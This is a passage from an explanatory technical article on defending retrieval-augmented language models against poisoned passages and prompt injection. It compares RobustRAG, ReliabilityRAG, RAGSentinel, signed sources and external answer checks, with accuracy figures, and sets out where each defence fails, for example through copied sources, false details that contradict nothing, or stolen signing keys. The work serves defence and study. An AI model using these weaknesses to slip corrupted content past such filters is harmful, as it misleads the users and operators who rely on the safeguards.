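Counting votes is harder with free text because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages.

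Xiang and colleagues calculated certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly whatever the attacker writes. The results below are for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. The certified figures assume that one passage is corrupted.

| Task | No passages | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
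| Recent news, short answers | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Search-engine questions, short answers | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

A fallback would be nearly useless for short answers about recent news, where the baseline accuracy is 2%, while RobustRAG guarantees 34%. This guarantee is a lower bound on robustness, and accuracy under actual attacks is an upper bound. When a passage contained a prompt injection, RobustRAG answered 64% of these questions correctly, compared with 1% for ordinary retrieval, so its true robustness to one corrupted passage is between 34% and 64% on this set of 100 questions.

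The number of passages in each group determines how much the system trusts the retrieved passages. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer but leave fewer votes, and putting all ten passages in one group is ordinary retrieval. For one version of RobustRAG with the Mistral 7B model, reading three passages at a time eliminated a 7-point loss of accuracy when there was no attack, but lowered the certified accuracy. Reading passages separately took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

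### Where voting fails

Some questions can be answered only by combining passages. Suppose a user asks which university the architect of a library attended, and one passage names the architect while another describes her education. If the system reads ten passages in five neighbouring pairs and the two useful ones are in random positions, they share a pair only one time in nine. Even then, only one of the five votes can be right. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each.

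Voting also doesn't help when the passages are copies of one page, because the copies add no new evidence. With the accuracy assumed in the table of votes, a vote among ten copies is right 80% of the time, compared with 97% for ten independent passages. An attacker who changes the page before others copy it changes every vote. A system should therefore count independent sources rather than passages, which requires knowing where each passage came from.

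Votes can also be correlated because the same model, or similar models, produced them. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between language models that grade answers as a panel. By the standard formula for correlated errors, ten graders with a correlation of 0.3 reduce random error only as much as 2.7 independent graders would, and ten with a correlation of 0.7 only as much as 1.4 would.

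When most votes are corrupt, collecting more of them makes the result worse. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), three of five model agents were corrupted, and the accuracy of majority voting fell from 46% with one response to 27% with 40. *RoPoLL* notes that no method can identify the truth from a mostly corrupt set of votes without further information. One remedy is to block bad passages before the vote. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives conditions under which the search step withstands poisoned documents.

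### Filters that keep whole passages

Reducing each answer to keywords discards information, which explains much of RobustRAG's loss on biographies. Later designs use the separate readings to select passages, then give the model the full text of those passages.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to check every pair of separate answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of documents the search engine ranked higher. The table gives its results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. The attack is a prompt injection in the first or the last document, whichever did more damage.

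| Method | Search-engine questions, no attack | Under attack | Biographies, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the benefit of retrieval and lost little under attack. The attacks were fixed, so the scores under attack are only upper bounds on how well it would do against the worst attack. The paper also proves that if attackers corrupt up to a fifth of the documents, the chance of selecting a bad one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof requires a classifier that reports false contradictions in fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest documents when there are eight honest documents, and in fewer than one in 80 when there are 40.

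The theorem also assumes the classifier usually detects a contradiction between a malicious answer and an honest one. Shen, Imana and colleagues argue that an attacker with a specific goal, such as promoting a product, has to contradict the honest documents. But a false detail the honest documents don't mention can still go undetected. The classifier they used was about 91% accurate on standard test pairs but 70% accurate on pairs written to be difficult, and an attacker would choose difficult ones.

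Two designs from 2026 compare numerical representations of passages instead of their answers. One of them, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), forms every possible subset of a given size and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. For example, ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are corrupted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are corrupted, only 21 are clean and the guarantee fails. The method bounds how far corruption can move the representation of the selected passages, but not how far it can change the answer, and a small movement may correspond to a changed date or a missing "not". On one dataset with 20% of passages poisoned, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. The method focuses on false statements and does not aim to stop prompt injection.

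*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model. It then finds the geometric median of these changes, a version of the median for many dimensions, and discards documents far from it. The researchers prove that the remaining documents are all clean if most documents are honest and the bad ones are far enough from the honest ones in this representation, but false documents are not guaranteed to be that far away. They criticize methods that check agreement between texts because an attacker can write several documents that support one another and closely resemble the honest ones. Their tests included attackers who knew the method but could not query the separate model.

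A system can also limit the kind of influence a passage has. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) converts passages into structured claims before any agent can act on them. A command hidden in a passage then can't reach the agent directly, but a false claim still can.

### Information about reliability

A system can achieve better combinations of consistency and robustness if it has information that separates good documents from bad ones. Adjusting how much it trusts its documents only moves it along the existing frontier. In the opening example (70% alone, 95% with a correct document, 20% with a misleading one), suppose 60% of correct documents carry a trusted publisher's digital signature and no misleading ones do. A model that follows only signed documents has 85% consistency and 70% robustness. A model that follows a random 60% of documents also has 85% consistency, but only 40% robustness.

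A model that relies on signatures loses the benefit of honest documents that nobody signed, which lowers consistency by 10 points here. Signatures also do not protect against a trusted publisher's mistakes. If an attacker steals the signing key, robustness falls to 20%.

Search rankings provide weaker information, and researchers disagree about whether to use them. Xiang and colleagues treat rankings and timestamps as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them. Shen, Imana and colleagues reply that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation, so an attacker will have a harder time reaching the top of the results than the bottom.

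Their method for larger collections builds in this assumption. It draws 20 samples of two documents each from 50 search results, and each result is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The top document appears in about four samples, while the bottom one has a 2% chance of appearing in any. With GPT-4o-mini on recent news, an attack on the bottom document left accuracy at 77%, while an attack on the top document lowered it to 69%. Favoring higher-ranked results therefore helps against attackers who cannot reach the top results, but gives those who can more influence than an equal vote would.

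Giving a model this kind of information does not ensure that it will use it well. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, placed misleading documents in simulated conversations about topics such as health and finance. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B to weigh sources by recency, it acknowledged contradictions in 84% of cases, up from 43%. But the share of its final recommendations rated dangerous fell only from 94% to 89%. The automated ratings greatly exaggerated the danger, so these percentages are rough, but human raters confirmed that acknowledging a contradiction did not make a safe recommendation more likely. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model treated recent retrieval as a sign of reliability, even for documents that made false claims of authority.

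### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software around the model can enforce a reliability rule. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into claims, compares each with the retrieved evidence, and blocks the answer if the evidence contradicts too much of it. In a test with deliberately inserted contradictions, the system caught all of them and blocked 6.4% of the answers it should have allowed. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of such answers to catch every contradiction.

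In this system, a model decides whether the retrieved evidence supports or contradicts a claim, and it can be wrong. The proofs cover only the calculation that follows. If the evidence is corrupt, a false claim that agrees with it passes the check.

Koomullil applies the same approach to agents. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and a separate program allows it only if certain conditions hold. The program blocked 67% of inserted unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The program did not block any of the legitimate deletions in the test. The unsafe actions it missed got through because the conditions did not cover them.

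Checking against an independent source, such as software tests, the company's order records or the user, can catch errors that agree with the retrieved documents. These checks take time, and each helps only if the attacker cannot also control the source it uses.

### The designs compared

| Design | Loss when context is good | Bad advice it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit with a fallback | Varies by task, and at most 5% of the gain from correct examples at the best thresholds on most tasks | Any kind represented in the calibration set, on average | New kinds of attack, or a poor baseline |
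| RobustRAG | From none to about 10 points for Llama 2 7B | Any text, in a small number of passages | Copied sources, or answers spread over several passages |
| ReliabilityRAG | At most 1 point for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents | A minority of documents that contradict the honest ones | False details that contradict nothing |
| RAGSentinel | Small, with accuracy close to ordinary retrieval | A minority of false documents with unusual representations | False documents that resemble honest ones |
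| Signed sources | The benefit of all unsigned documents | Forgeries by anyone without a key | Stolen keys and publishers' mistakes |
| Checking answers against evidence | 6.4% of acceptable answers blocked | Answers that contradict the evidence | Corrupt evidence |
| Asking the user | Delay and interruptions | Claims that the user can verify | Approval without checking |

Several of these designs can work together because they fail for different reasons. A research assistant could group copied pages by source, filter out contradictions, and check important figures against an official database. Combining two votes over the same copied pages would add very little.

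### Choosing a trust setting

An operator first needs to measure performance on its own task without context, with good context and with bad context. *RAGStress* (2026) does this for five models, with four types of corruption at three levels of severity and 700 questions for each combination. Even with 700 questions, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 3.7 percentage points either way.

Suppose a defence costs c points of accuracy when the context is good and saves g points when it is bad, and an error caused by bad context costs s times as much as an ordinary error. By the same comparison of losses as for dropping a suspicious passage, the defence is worth using if the share of bad contexts is above

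c / (c + s × g).

ReliabilityRAG lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on search-engine questions by 0.6 points without an attack and raised it by 28.4 points under the more damaging attack. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worth using when more than 2.1% of searches are attacked. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A few hundred questions are too few to measure a 0.6-point loss reliably, so a careful operator would repeat the calculation with a larger loss. With a 3-point loss, the thresholds are about 10% and 1%.

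The share of attacked searches is often uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5% and all errors are equally serious, using the defence lowers average accuracy by at most 0.57 points, while omitting it lowers accuracy by up to 0.85 points, so the defence is the safer choice. But these figures are based on the attack used in the test, and the defence could help less against an attacker who adapts to it. Certified accuracy, when available, avoids this problem as long as the attacker stays within the assumed number of passages.

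For actions that are hard to reverse, the operator also has to decide when the agent should ask for confirmation. The payment agent in the previous section loses 10 when it refuses a genuine request and 10,000 when it obeys a forged one. Suppose it can also phone the supplier, which always reveals a forgery. If h is the chance that the request is forged, the expected loss is 10,000h for paying without phoning, 10(1 − h) for refusing, and 2 for phoning. The agent should pay without phoning if h is below 0.02%, phone if h is between 0.02% and 80%, and refuse if h is above 80%.

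If the check misses one forgery in ten, for example because a busy employee approves requests without reading them, the average cost of checking rises to 2 + 1,000h. Checking is then the best choice only when h is between about 0.02% and 0.8%, and above that range the agent should refuse.
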